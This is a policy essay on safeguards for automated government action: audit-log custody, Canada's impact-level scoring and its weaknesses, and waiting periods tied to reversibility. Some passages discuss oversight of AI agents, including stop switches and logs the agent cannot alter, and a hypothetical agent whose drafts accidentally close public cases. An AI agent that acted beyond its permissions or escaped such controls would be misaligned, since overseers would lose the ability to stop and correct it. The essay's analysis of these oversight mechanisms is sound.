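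The Presidential Records Act covers the White House, where an order for government-wide automated action might well originate. The Justice Department declared the act unconstitutional in April 2026. The American Historical Association, which sued, says White House lawyers made preserving records voluntary the next day. In May a judge ordered White House staff to comply with the law, according to Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026). On appeal, the administration maintains that the papers belong to Trump (Johnson, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026).

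### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's supplier to keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the body that uses the system. Other laws can require logs to be kept longer.

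Six months may be too short for people who, like Patti Jo Cahoo in Michigan, learn of an accusation late. The Act also leaves the contents of the log fairly open, listing specific minimum items only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Regulators can ask for the logs, but nobody outside the authority has to hold a copy, so an authority could satisfy all three articles with a log it can edit.

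These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, including benefits.

### Who should hold the log

A custodian must be independent of the agency, able to handle secret material, and legally empowered to act when entries are missing. No existing US body is strong in all three areas.

| Custodian | Independence | Access to secrets | Privacy risk | Legal power |
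|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Archives | Weak, since the president can dismiss the Archivist | Good, but usually only years later | Moderate | Must rely on the attorney general to sue |
| GAO | Strong, since only Congress can remove its head | Broad, with limits on intelligence work | Moderate | Can demand records and sue for them |
| Inspector general | Moderate, since the president can dismiss them | Very good | Low, because data stays close to the agency | Can investigate but cannot order the agency to stop |
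| Court | Strong | Possible under special procedures | Low if the court seals the file | Can issue orders and punish disobedience, but only in a lawsuit |
| Congressional committee | Depends on which party controls it | Varies by committee | High, because members may leak | Can issue subpoenas and withhold funds |
| Software vendor | Weak, since it wants to keep the contract | Limited to systems it runs | High | None of its own |

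Inspectors general have limited independence as custodians of audit logs, though they seem a natural choice because they already work inside agencies. The president can remove them, as Trump did with many in 2025, and an agency can cut their budgets. In December 2025, the NLRB accepted a $600,000 cut for its inspector general, who had asked for $2.3 million and warned that the office would not be able to maintain sufficient oversight.

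Vendors can collect logs most easily, and at the NLRB only Microsoft could have overridden the most powerful accounts. Fujitsu's role in Horizon is a reason not to rely on a vendor alone, because the company had its own faults to hide.

These bodies could divide the job. The agency could lodge fingerprints with several of them at once, since fingerprints disclose so little. But a fingerprint can only prove that a file has changed or disappeared, so someone outside the agency must hold a full copy to recover the file. A full copy of 140,000 people's income records would tempt thieves, so GAO could store it in encrypted form while a court held the keys. If a judge later ordered the agency to erase someone's data, the court could destroy the key to that person's entry and leave the chain of fingerprints intact.

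A system that waits for an outside custodian's receipt before acting also needs a rule for when the custodian's computers are down. The safe rule for stopping benefits is to keep paying them, while the safe rule for blocking a cyberattack is to act at once and send the log entry as soon as the connection returns.

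## Canada's directive: safeguards that rise with irreversibility

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the best-known rule that ties safeguards to reversibility. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the government's internal operations, brought it into effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply from April 2020. Each automated system gets an impact level from I to IV, based partly on how easily the effects of its decisions can be reversed, and systems at higher levels must have stricter safeguards.

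The directive covers any technology that makes an administrative decision or helps an official make one. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a benefit or opening an investigation. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software built on simple rules, unless the software only does calculations or applies criteria already set out in law, such as a minimum age. A system like MiDAS would probably be covered, because deciding whether someone meant to cheat takes judgement. The American memorandum M-25-21, by contrast, leaves out purely rule-based software and exempts certified pilot projects from the full safeguards. In Canada, a pilot project is covered as soon as its results affect real people.

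### The four levels

This table follows the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The deputy head is the most senior civil servant in a department.

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | None | None |
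| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must decide | At least one expert | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation. From Level II upwards, it must also give anyone who is refused a benefit an explanation of their own case.

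The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the Treasury Board's staff, reviews the directive regularly and proposed changes in late 2024. Its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the four grades of reversibility. A Level IV decision would "likely have very high, irreversible and perpetual impacts", where the 2023 text had said only that such decisions often lead to them. But the draft also added the context in which the system operates and the sensitivity of its data to the description of every level. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explains that this would bring the descriptions closer to what departments assess.

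Under the draft, a senior official would have to approve even Level I and II systems, and staff would have to be able to override them. Departments would also record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and use these records to correct problems. The review considered banning some uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime, but none of its examples depended on whether the effects could be reversed.

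The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* summarises the changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, but does not mention reversibility. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, reversibility still counts towards a system's level, and the level still determines how much humans must be involved.

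### How a department works out its level

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire. A department fills it in when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final result. There are 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

The level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum score of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77) deducts 15% from its risk score.

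Suppose a benefits agency's system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the agency also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. Any system that starts with between about 87 and 99 risk points drops the same way if it earns as many mitigation points. A system with good mitigation stays at Level IV only if it starts with at least about 150 of the 169 risk points.

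The drop from Level III to Level II matters because software can make the final decision at Level II. The agency could then stop 140,000 payments within an hour. At Level III, an official must decide each case. At five minutes a case, a team of 50 working seven-hour days would need about 33 working days, which is longer than the courts took to issue their first orders in the foreign-student cases. Requiring a human decision would therefore slow the agency down, although nobody designed the requirement for that purpose.

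It works only if the officials examine the cases. If they spend ten seconds on each, the same team finishes in little more than a day. The 2024 draft would have required them to review the software's output "for accuracy and appropriateness", but set no minimum review time and no limit on cases per official.

The 15% deduction is defensible, because a well-managed system is less dangerous than a carelessly managed one and departments have a reason to invest in mitigation if it can lower their level. But the mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and many of them are unrelated to whether anyone can undo a decision. In an older version of the questionnaire, a process for challenging decisions and the ability to override the system each earned two points. If they still carry a similar weight, a department could lack both and still qualify for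 the deduction.

### How much reversibility counts

Only one risk question is about reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wording for the 2025 update gives four possible answers: "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible" (*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 2025). A separate question asks how long the effects could last.

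Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a published assessment of a machine-learning model for unemployment insurance. New information, such as a late record from an employer, can change what a claimant should have received, which leads to about 300,000 recalculations a year. The model predicts whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where it expects no change and have officers review the others first.

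The department answered "reversible", which added one point. Connecting the model to other computer systems and using data from several sources each added four. The system scored 30 points in total, 18 of them for questions about data, and was placed at Level I.

If each worse answer to the reversibility question adds one point, an answer of "irreversible" would have raised the total from 30 to 33. On the current scale, those totals are 18% and 20% of the maximum, so the system would be at Level I either way. The questionnaire has changed since then, and a grave, irreversible decision would also score highly on the questions about rights, health and money. Even so, all 20 impact questions now carry a total of 52 points, slightly fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no other risk points would score 31%, which is Level II.

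The directive therefore describes Level IV as irreversible but does not automatically place irreversible decisions at that level. It could let a system make such decisions without a human if the system used little sensitive data and scored low elsewhere.

The form also asked the department to explain why the effects would be reversible and brief. The department answered that the model would reduce the backlog and ease the workload on officers, and it used the same paragraph to answer five other questions. It gave more information in a later answer, reporting that the model correctly identified 90% of the claims with no change and that, in the worst case, the model would wrongly close the file of someone owed a higher benefit.

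Officers would recalculate such a claim if the person asked, and would check some closed cases at random, so the mistake is reversible in principle. But the rules that applied to the assessment did not require a department to give notice that it was using a Level I system, so an underpaid claimant would have had little reason to ask for a recalculation. The 2024 draft proposed notice at every level, but through a general announcement on websites and in offices, not a letter to each person.

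A single answer also works poorly for acts such as stopping a payment, which become harder to undo over time. The agency must give one answer for all its claimants, and an optimistic official could choose "reversible" in good faith.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, so not knowing whether an effect can be undone lowers the level. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for AI agents instead treats any unfamiliar tool as irreversible until someone has classified it. That default is safer because officials are most likely to be unsure about new kinds of system.

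### The guide on AI agents

The questionnaire grades a whole system before launch, but an AI agent may choose its steps as it goes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* adds advice about individual actions, under two principles.

Bounded autonomy means a department limits in advance which data, tools and permissions an agent has. It might label the agent "read only" or "draft only", and allow it to send or update only for the step that needs it. The guide also recommends limits on how often an agent can act.

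Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return it to a safe state. The stop switch should be outside the agent, and a separate system that the agent cannot change should log everything the agent does. This protects the log from a faulty or hijacked agent, but not from the department, which may hold the only copy.

The most specific advice concerns actions that alter a system's state, such as sending a message, spending money or updating a record. A person should confirm each of these unless its expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is "trivially reversible". Even a low-impact action therefore needs confirmation if nobody can undo it. This is a better test than the questionnaire, where a low score on one question can make up for a high score on another.

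Some of an agent's actions cannot be fully undone. For these, the guide recommends previews, human approval and ways to correct the result. It also recommends that lawyers identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because its actions could not be fully undone. This comes close to a presumption against irreversible automated steps, but the department may go ahead unless the legal review finds a problem.

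A hypothetical case in the guide shows why limiting an agent's permissions is not enough. A department uses an agent to draft replies to the public but does not let it close cases. During a busy period, the agent's drafts trigger a ticketing system feature that marks cases as resolved. The agent pauses automatically and alerts staff, who reopen the cases using a procedure they tested before launch. This error is easy to reverse, but if the ticketing system had sent each person a refusal, some might have given up on their claims before anyone corrected it.

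The guide also warns that people who confirm an agent's actions all day grow tired and start to treat its suggestions as decisions. It asks departments to plan how much oversight they will need and who will provide it. It suggests measuring how long staff take to pause an agent and fix a mistake, and how many cases the mistake affected. Outside reviewers could also use these figures if departments published them.

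All of this is guidance, and most of it is phrased as what departments "should" do. Letting an agent spend money unchecked breaks a binding rule only if the directive or another policy forbids it. The guide tells departments to check whether the directive applies, which it often will if the agent helps decide who gets a benefit.

### Who checks the departments

Departments score their own systems using the questionnaire. Experts must review systems at Level II and above, and the 2024 draft made clear that they should examine the questionnaire as well. But if a department scores its system too low, the system can end up at Level I, where no expert would catch the error.

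An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire displayed the current score and invited officials to use it "as many times as you need". This helps a team compare designs before building anything, and it also lets the team find out which answers would bring the system down a level.

Publication is the main check on this. Anyone can read the unemployment-insurance assessment and see that its reasons do not match the question. But readers can judge only what a department has published. During the third review, in 2022, outside groups asked for open data on which institutions were complying (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*).

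In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat aimed to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that it was not satisfied either. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary of how the system meets the directive and submit it before launch. The Secretariat would publish an overview every year. Some version of this proposal seems to have been adopted, because the current instructions refer to two reporting requirements where the 2023 text had one. A signed summary gives an auditor someone to hold responsible, but it is still the department's own account of its compliance.

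By November 2025 the government had also published a first version of a register of its AI systems. Officials compiled it partly from the published assessments and partly from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The register includes systems that the directive doesn't cover, so a listed system with no published assessment is not necessarily breaking the rules. Outsiders can still use the register to look for missing assessments.

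The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that recommends legal reforms, has drafted rules on the same subject for European governments. Its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* would become binding only where a legislature adopted them.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under the law that created it. This is a serious gap because a tax authority can take money from almost anyone, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair arose in that country's tax authority. The directive also excludes the armed forces, although it covers the defence department.

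National security systems are also excluded. The Government of Canada encourages departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement that would not harm national security, and notes that in some cases they can complete and publish an assessment without revealing secrets. This advice is sensible, but departments choose whether to follow it. A system that helped decide who loses a security clearance, and the career that depends on it, might have no binding level. Other departments can ask a government review board for an exception if they explain why they cannot comply with a requirement.

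For the systems it covers, the directive requires approval, explanation and human decisions, but no waiting period. The approvals come from within the executive. Even at Level IV, final approval comes from a committee of ministers, who may have ordered the policy that the software will carry out.

A department must publish its assessment before it starts using a system, but it could do so only a day before. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. Neither the 2023 text that followed nor the 2024 draft set a minimum interval between publication and use.

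Individuals get no waiting period either. They receive the explanation with the decision, so if an agency wrongly ended someone's benefit, the claimant might get clear reasons on the day the payments stopped. Those reasons would help with an appeal, but the claimant would have to pay rent without the benefit in the meantime.

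## Proposed rules: waiting periods and presumptions for automated acts

Canada ties its safeguards to reversibility but never requires automated systems to delay an action. US law imposes many waiting periods, but their length depends little on whether the act can be undone. A rule for automated government action could tie waiting periods to reversibility. Legislators and scholars have proposed parts of such a rule, though the bills mostly focus on human review and appeals.

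### Why slowness can protect people

Michael Livermore, a law professor, argues in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that liberal democracies depend on friction, meaning resistance from the officials who must carry out orders. Livermore uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support human institutions and "algoarchy" for one in which this resistance is gone. Keeping humans in the loop doesn't prevent an algoarchy if they are isolated workers clicking "approve" all day.

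Human institutions do not always resist, however. In *Frictionless Government and Foreign Relations*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2024) examine periods when both parties in Congress and the president overwhelmingly agreed. Their examples include the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and the torture of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. Thousands of people carried out these policies without help from AI. Deeks and Eichensehr suggest adding friction, for instance by requiring officials to hear a dissenting case, give reasons and revisit the policy later.

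Some friction only does harm. Gao, in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, gives the example of language barriers that keep people away from public services, which AI translation can lower. A sensible rule would slow automated acts against people but let software answer their questions or pay them sooner.

A waiting period is a modest safeguard. It gives people outside the agency time to contest an order, though it can't make the program itself do so. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that if AI agents punished every minor offence, people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before they could reach a court.

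### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting before an irreversible choice can be valuable because new information may arrive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing it now would rule out preserving it later, so waiting keeps both choices open. The quasi-option value is the amount by which waiting raises the expected benefit.

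Suppose an agency wants to shred a warehouse of old case files, which would save $100,000 in storage. There is a 30% chance that the files contain evidence worth $300,000 to people with claims against the government. Shredding them today has an expected benefit of

$100,000 − 0.3 × $300,000 = $10,000

so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But if the agency waits a month, at a cost of $5,000, an archivist can find out what the files contain. The agency then shreds them only if they are worthless, which gives an expected benefit of

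0.7 × $100,000 − $5,000 = $65,000

Waiting is therefore worth $55,000 more than acting at once.

That gain depends on the archivist. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that postponing a decision has no benefit if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting. If the warehouse stays locked all month, the agency has wasted $5,000.

The original model also assumed that information arrives over time whatever the decision maker does, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But government mistakes often come to light only after someone tells the people affected and they reply. Other mistakes appear only once the agency has begun to act, and a staged rollout will reveal more of these than a waiting period.

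The few attempts to measure quasi-option value have produced different estimates of its size. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for cleaner water. Neither result is a good guide to decisions about stopping benefits, so a legislature would need its own evidence.

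### What people have proposed

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article about AI agents in general, including those in business and government, makes the proposal closest to a waiting period for software. For certain actions, Perez would require an interval between the instruction and its irreversible effect, so that an authorised person could intervene. For example, a bank might hold a transfer before settling it, or a computer system might keep a deleted file recoverable. The interval would apply only where the possible harm justified it, with exceptions where delay would be dangerous. Perez does not suggest how long the interval should be.

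To show that stopping AI systems is a problem, Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. That figure probably exaggerates how often attempts to stop AI fail, because a database of harms will miss many cases where someone intervened in time. Perez's survey of 40 laws and other AI governance documents provides stronger evidence. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could resume.

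Other proposals deal with neighbouring problems:

- Wyoming Legislature's *Regulation of AI automated decision-making systems* (2026) is a working draft for the 2027 session, not yet approved for introduction. It would forbid state and local bodies to make consequential decisions by software unless a trained employee with the power to change the result reviewed each one. The agency would have to record that employee's name. The draft contains no waiting period, and the legislature's staff asked whether to add a duty to notify the person affected.
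- U.S. Senate's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), a bill from Gary Peters and Thom Tillis that did not become law, counted the denial of a benefit to an eligible person as an "adverse incident". Suppliers of high-risk AI would have had to report such incidents, and agencies would have had a contractual right to suspend the system.
- In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones introduced a bill in September 2024 that would have given people the information they need to challenge an automated decision, as well as an independent service to resolve disputes. Computer Weekly reports that public bodies would also have had to publish impact assessments.
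- Michael Karanicolas, another law professor, calls in The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* (2025) for public feedback before irreversible changes. Agencies should also plan how to retire an AI system, since a court ruling against it could cast doubt on years of earlier enforcement.
- Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes model rules for public bodies that give an easily reversible decision a risk value of 0 and an irreversible one a value of 3 or more. As in Canada, the score affects how carefully the authority must assess the system. It does not delay the decision.

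### A waiting period written for software

A legislature could build most of a waiting period from existing laws. The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

| Design choice | Possible rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Any act against a person that software executes, with or without human sign-off | New |
| Volume threshold | At least 100 people under one instruction, or any number if the act is irreversible | New |
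| Start of the clock | Public notice or delivery of the individual notice, whichever is later | Extends US rules on new regulations and computer matching |
| Length | None for restorable acts, 14 days for compensable acts, 30 days for irreversible acts | The Computer Matching Act's default is 30 days; linking the length to reversibility is new |
| Extension | Until a court's first ruling, if someone sues in time | Extends the EU procurement standstill |
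| Shortening | By a court, or by the agency for a few days in a listed emergency | Adapts Perez's limits on emergency orders |

The rules would be safer if they defined the acts they cover by effect rather than by technology. The US Computer Matching Act applies only when a computer compares certain records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection*, GAO found that agencies disagreed about which programs this included, partly because the president's budget office had given unclear guidance. One of the exceptions suggests a better test. The *Privacy Act* exempts comparisons that an agency makes within its own records, unless the purpose is to take adverse action against federal staff. A new law could apply that test to everyone.

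Wyoming's draft covers decisions about rights, benefits and obligations "provided by law". The legislature's staff warn that this wording might leave out some competitive grants.

Reversibility should not be the only test either. Nobody can unsend an email confirming an appointment, but holding every such email for 30 days would be absurd. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat their classes as an addition to limits based on severity.

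**Volume threshold.** An agency could avoid a threshold of 100 by dividing 140,000 people into batches of 99, so the law should count everyone affected by the same instruction or criteria, even if the agency spreads its actions across several programs or days. A threshold also leaves individuals unprotected. It should not apply to irreversible acts such as detention, because a person wrongly detained by software is harmed just as much when no one else is affected.

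**Starting the waiting period.** The public notice should state what the agency will do, to how many people, on what criteria and under which law. It needn't name anyone. It would let a union or charity prepare one case for the whole group while each person checks their own record. The waiting period should not start until the individual notice reaches its recipient, so a message in an online account that someone abandoned years ago should not count. If the agency then changes its criteria or its model, the waiting period should restart, because people will have checked their records against the old version.

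If a warning would defeat the purpose, as with a freeze on stolen money, the agency could apply to a judge in private, as police do for a search warrant, and give notice afterwards.

**Shortening the wait.** Perez's model is a government order to cut off a dangerous AI agent. The order would give reasons, expire after a short time unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and allow prompt review. The same conditions would suit an agency that claims it can't wait. For example, an agency that immediately blocked a hacked account would have to unblock it after three days unless someone outside the agency agreed to an extension.

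### When a wait is worth its cost

A simple rule can guide the length. For each person affected, waiting is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *c* × *W*

Here *p* is the chance that review stops the act, *L* is the irreparable loss, *c* is the harm from one day's delay, and *W* is the number of days. The left side resembles Bray's measure of what a court risks by doing nothing.

If review has a 5% chance of stopping an act and each day of delay costs $20, a 14-day wait costs $280. When the irreparable loss would be $10,000, the wait saves an expected $500 and is worthwhile. When the loss would be $1,000, it saves only $50, and the agency should go ahead without it. The longest wait that could pay for itself is the expected saving divided by the daily cost, which is 25 days in the first case and two and a half in the second. Waiting periods should therefore be longer for acts that risk greater irreparable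 loss.

A high error rate, such as that of Michigan's MiDAS, can justify a wait even when the loss is small. If review would stop half of an agency's acts, a loss of $1,000 is enough to justify a 14-day wait, because the wait saves an average of $500 per act.

*p* depends on *W*, which complicates the rule. A court that needs two weeks to respond will stop almost nothing in the first week, and most people who object will do so within a month. The probabilities in the next table are invented, but they follow this pattern. The table assumes a loss of $10,000 and a cost of $20 per day.

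| Days of waiting | Chance that review stops the act | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | $100 | $140 | −$40 |
| 14 | 5% | $500 | $280 | $220 |
| 21 | 6% | $600 | $420 | $180 |
| 30 | 6.5% | $650 | $600 | $50 |

The shortest wait is the worst choice, because it delays government action but ends before review can do much. The same threshold appeared when software could finish the whole job within an hour. A legislature that wants a compromise between 14 days and no wait might do better to choose no wait and spend the money on faster courts.

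No official could estimate *p* and *L* for each of 140,000 people, so the law would have to set waiting periods for whole classes of acts. It should classify an act by the effects it will have had by the time a court could realistically correct it. For instance, a stopped benefit can be restored at first, but the recipient may have been evicted by the time a court could act.

Shi and DiFranzo similarly conclude that people checking AI agents should concentrate their attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. For example, a check made after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it.

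### Making the agency justify haste

A waiting period could work alongside a presumption against irreversible automated steps. To take such a step at once, an agency would have to show that it could neither wait nor use a reversible method. Otherwise, the act would be invalid.

Making premature acts invalid would be a stronger sanction than most of those available now. If the agency stopped a benefit too early, the benefit would remain due, and the claimant would not have to prove that the agency acted wilfully. Similarly, a worker dismissed too early would still be on the payroll.

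But declaring the act invalid does not help once a confidential file is public. For acts like that, the presumption has to be built into the software, so that the system cannot publish without separate authorisation. Perez describes a similar reversal in proposals for computer chips that would stop running AI unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their permission.

Germany already has a kind of presumption against fully automated decisions. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue one only if a law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement. A computer may apply a fixed fee but not decide whether someone deserves leniency. This rule would exclude many of the tasks for which a language model is most useful, such as judging whether a hospital needs a contract. Taxes and social benefits have separate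 rules.

Under German law, when someone formally objects to a decision or challenges it in court, the authority usually can't enforce it until the dispute is over. Exceptions include public charges and urgent police measures, and an authority can also order immediate enforcement if it cites a special public interest. This protection is limited because a decision that breaches section 35a is normally unlawful but still effective, so it stands unless somebody challenges it in time.

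*Automation of administrative proceedings*, by Sharp, Nespor and Klimentova, discusses a Czech proposal from late 2024 to permit some automated steps. Austria's parliament is due to debate a broader bill this autumn and winter. According to *No human required*, by the campaign group epicenter.works, the bill would allow fully automated decisions across most of the administration, and regulations would determine which ones. People would have two weeks to challenge a decision, while the authority could revoke it for up to two months, sometimes by citing only a "systemic" error.

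A power to withdraw a whole batch of faulty decisions could be very useful, since Australian officials kept issuing Robodebt demands while tribunals rejected them one at a time. But the bill gives that power to the authority that made the mistake. A fairer version would let an outside body trigger the withdrawal and give people as much time to object to a decision as the authority gets to reverse it.

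**The EU's General Data Protection Regulation** prohibits some automated decisions by default. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Public bodies mostly rely on the exception for laws, so how well people are protected depends on what each legislature writes. Article 22 also sets no waiting period, so software can carry out a decision before a human looks at it.

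**The United Kingdom** inherited Article 22 and loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*, written while the Act was still a bill, objects to keeping the stricter rule only for decisions based on certain sensitive data, such as health records. The objection is sound, because losing a home does as much harm when the decision is based on an ordinary rent account. For other significant decisions, people can ask for human intervention and contest the result, but only after the decision has been made.

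The presumption in English law that computers work properly made it hard for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon's figures. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, which had been a nuisance in simple cases such as those involving a breath-testing machine, and the repeal brought back the presumption.

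AI makes such a presumption harder to defend. In July 2026 a British tribunal judge found that the Home Office had refused a woman's asylum claim by citing a policy document that appears never to have existed. The judge thought AI had probably invented it, according to epicenter.works. The Home Office could have checked the reference in minutes, but it is much harder for an asylum seeker to prove that a government document doesn't exist. So the party that holds the records should have to prove they are right.

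### Will anyone use the time?

One objection to waiting periods is that agencies will let them expire without reviewing the pending act. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, a US Agriculture Department official, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will reports that Rojas would rather let AI tools do the work "and then report back to us". He would allow this only for agents with minimal privileges, on well-analysed networks that staff monitor continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans involved.

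The Michigan case gives the objection some support, because people had time to respond to MiDAS and the false accusations still continued. If a department can't check its software's decisions today, 30 more days won't give it the staff to do so. By Fisher's reasoning, a wait has drawbacks and no benefit if nobody learns anything during it.

But the agency is not the only possible user of the time. Suppose each person who receives a notice has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a lawyer and suing before the wait ends. If *N* people receive one and act independently, the chance of at least one lawsuit is

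1 − 0.999^*N*

If each affected person independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of challenging an automated action, the chance of at least one challenge is 5% for 50 people, 95% for 3,000, and nearly 100% for 140,000. Large automated actions are therefore the most likely to be challenged, if people know about them. But since *Trump v. CASA*, one lawsuit may not protect everyone affected, so a statute would have to pause the whole action when a court finds a probable fault in the action's criteria.

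For smaller groups, the law could require the agency to check a random sample of the decisions by hand and publish the error rate before the waiting period ended. If the agency had too few staff to check 150 cases, the wait would continue. A staff shortage would then delay the agency's own plans, whereas at present the burden falls on the people whose cases the software gets wrong.

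## What delay costs

Making an agency wait also harms people, because many government acts help someone. A family may miss its rent if an agency must wait before granting a benefit, whereas a wait before ending one gives the recipient a few more payments. Some critics of administrative procedure also argue that requirements pile up until agencies hardly act at all.

### Ossification

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that US rulemaking had become "ossified" since the mid-1970s. Courts, presidents and Congress had each added requirements, such as cost-benefit reviews. Together these made rulemaking so slow and expensive that agencies delayed new rules for years or avoided making them.

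Caputo describes how changing one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles recently took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification* calls the rulemaking process "broken" and reports that some agencies have effectively given up on using rules to meet their legal goals.

Bagley (2019) explains in *The Procedure Fetish* why delay favours people who want nothing to change. Agency managers oversee many projects, so even a small extra task can wait a long time for their attention. Meanwhile, opponents can lobby Congress and the White House, and an election may bring in officials who drop the plan. About one in three court challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies spend time preparing for lawsuits or weaken their plans to avoid them. Bagley counts the 60-day wait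 for major rules among the burdens that have accumulated on agencies.

The thesis did not hold up well when researchers tested it on large numbers of rules. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies. According to Cary Coglianese's review in Jotwell, an online law journal, they measured how long agencies took on 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006. The rules came from a twice-yearly list in which agencies report their non-routine rules. Yackee and Yackee then compared rules that needed extra steps, such as review by the president's budget office, with rules that did not, controlling for deadlines and departmental budgets.

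Agencies finished most of the rules well within two years. Rules that went through budget-office review took less time than others, perhaps because agencies gave them more attention. Review was associated with extra delay only for the minority of rules that had already taken more than about 21 months.

The data began after ossification had supposedly set in, so a second study by the same researchers, *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012), compared the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990. It found the evidence for serious ossification "mixed at best". *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again concluded that the fears may be exaggerated, although agency leaders may not be the best judges of how fast their agencies work.

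Bagley is unconvinced because these studies mostly count ordinary rules, while the complaint was always about the few with large economic effects. An agency might also issue many weak rules in place of a few strong ones, and a more complex world should have produced more rules over time. The 2010 data also can't include rules that an agency never began because the process looked hopeless.

Other research suggests that procedure only partly explains an agency's pace. Potter, in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, argues that agencies choose their timing strategically. Raso's *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (2019) reports that agencies avoided rulemaking procedures for more than 90% of rules when a lawsuit was unlikely. Carrigan and Mills found that courts seemed more likely to overturn economically significant rules that agencies had finished faster.

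None of these studies tested a short, fixed wait before an individual act. Thirty days would add about 4% to a two-year rulemaking, and an agency would know the length in advance. Bagley's point about opponents applies more directly, since a waiting period is meant to give opponents time. But an industry with lobbyists needs that time much less than a person about to lose a benefit.

### Emergency payments

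Delay can do the most harm in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an estimated 46 million Americans, or one worker in four, relied on unemployment insurance. The share of claims that states paid on time fell from 97% before the pandemic to below 60% as applications surged, according to Stanford RegLab (2023). Millions of people therefore waited for money even though officials were trying to pay quickly.

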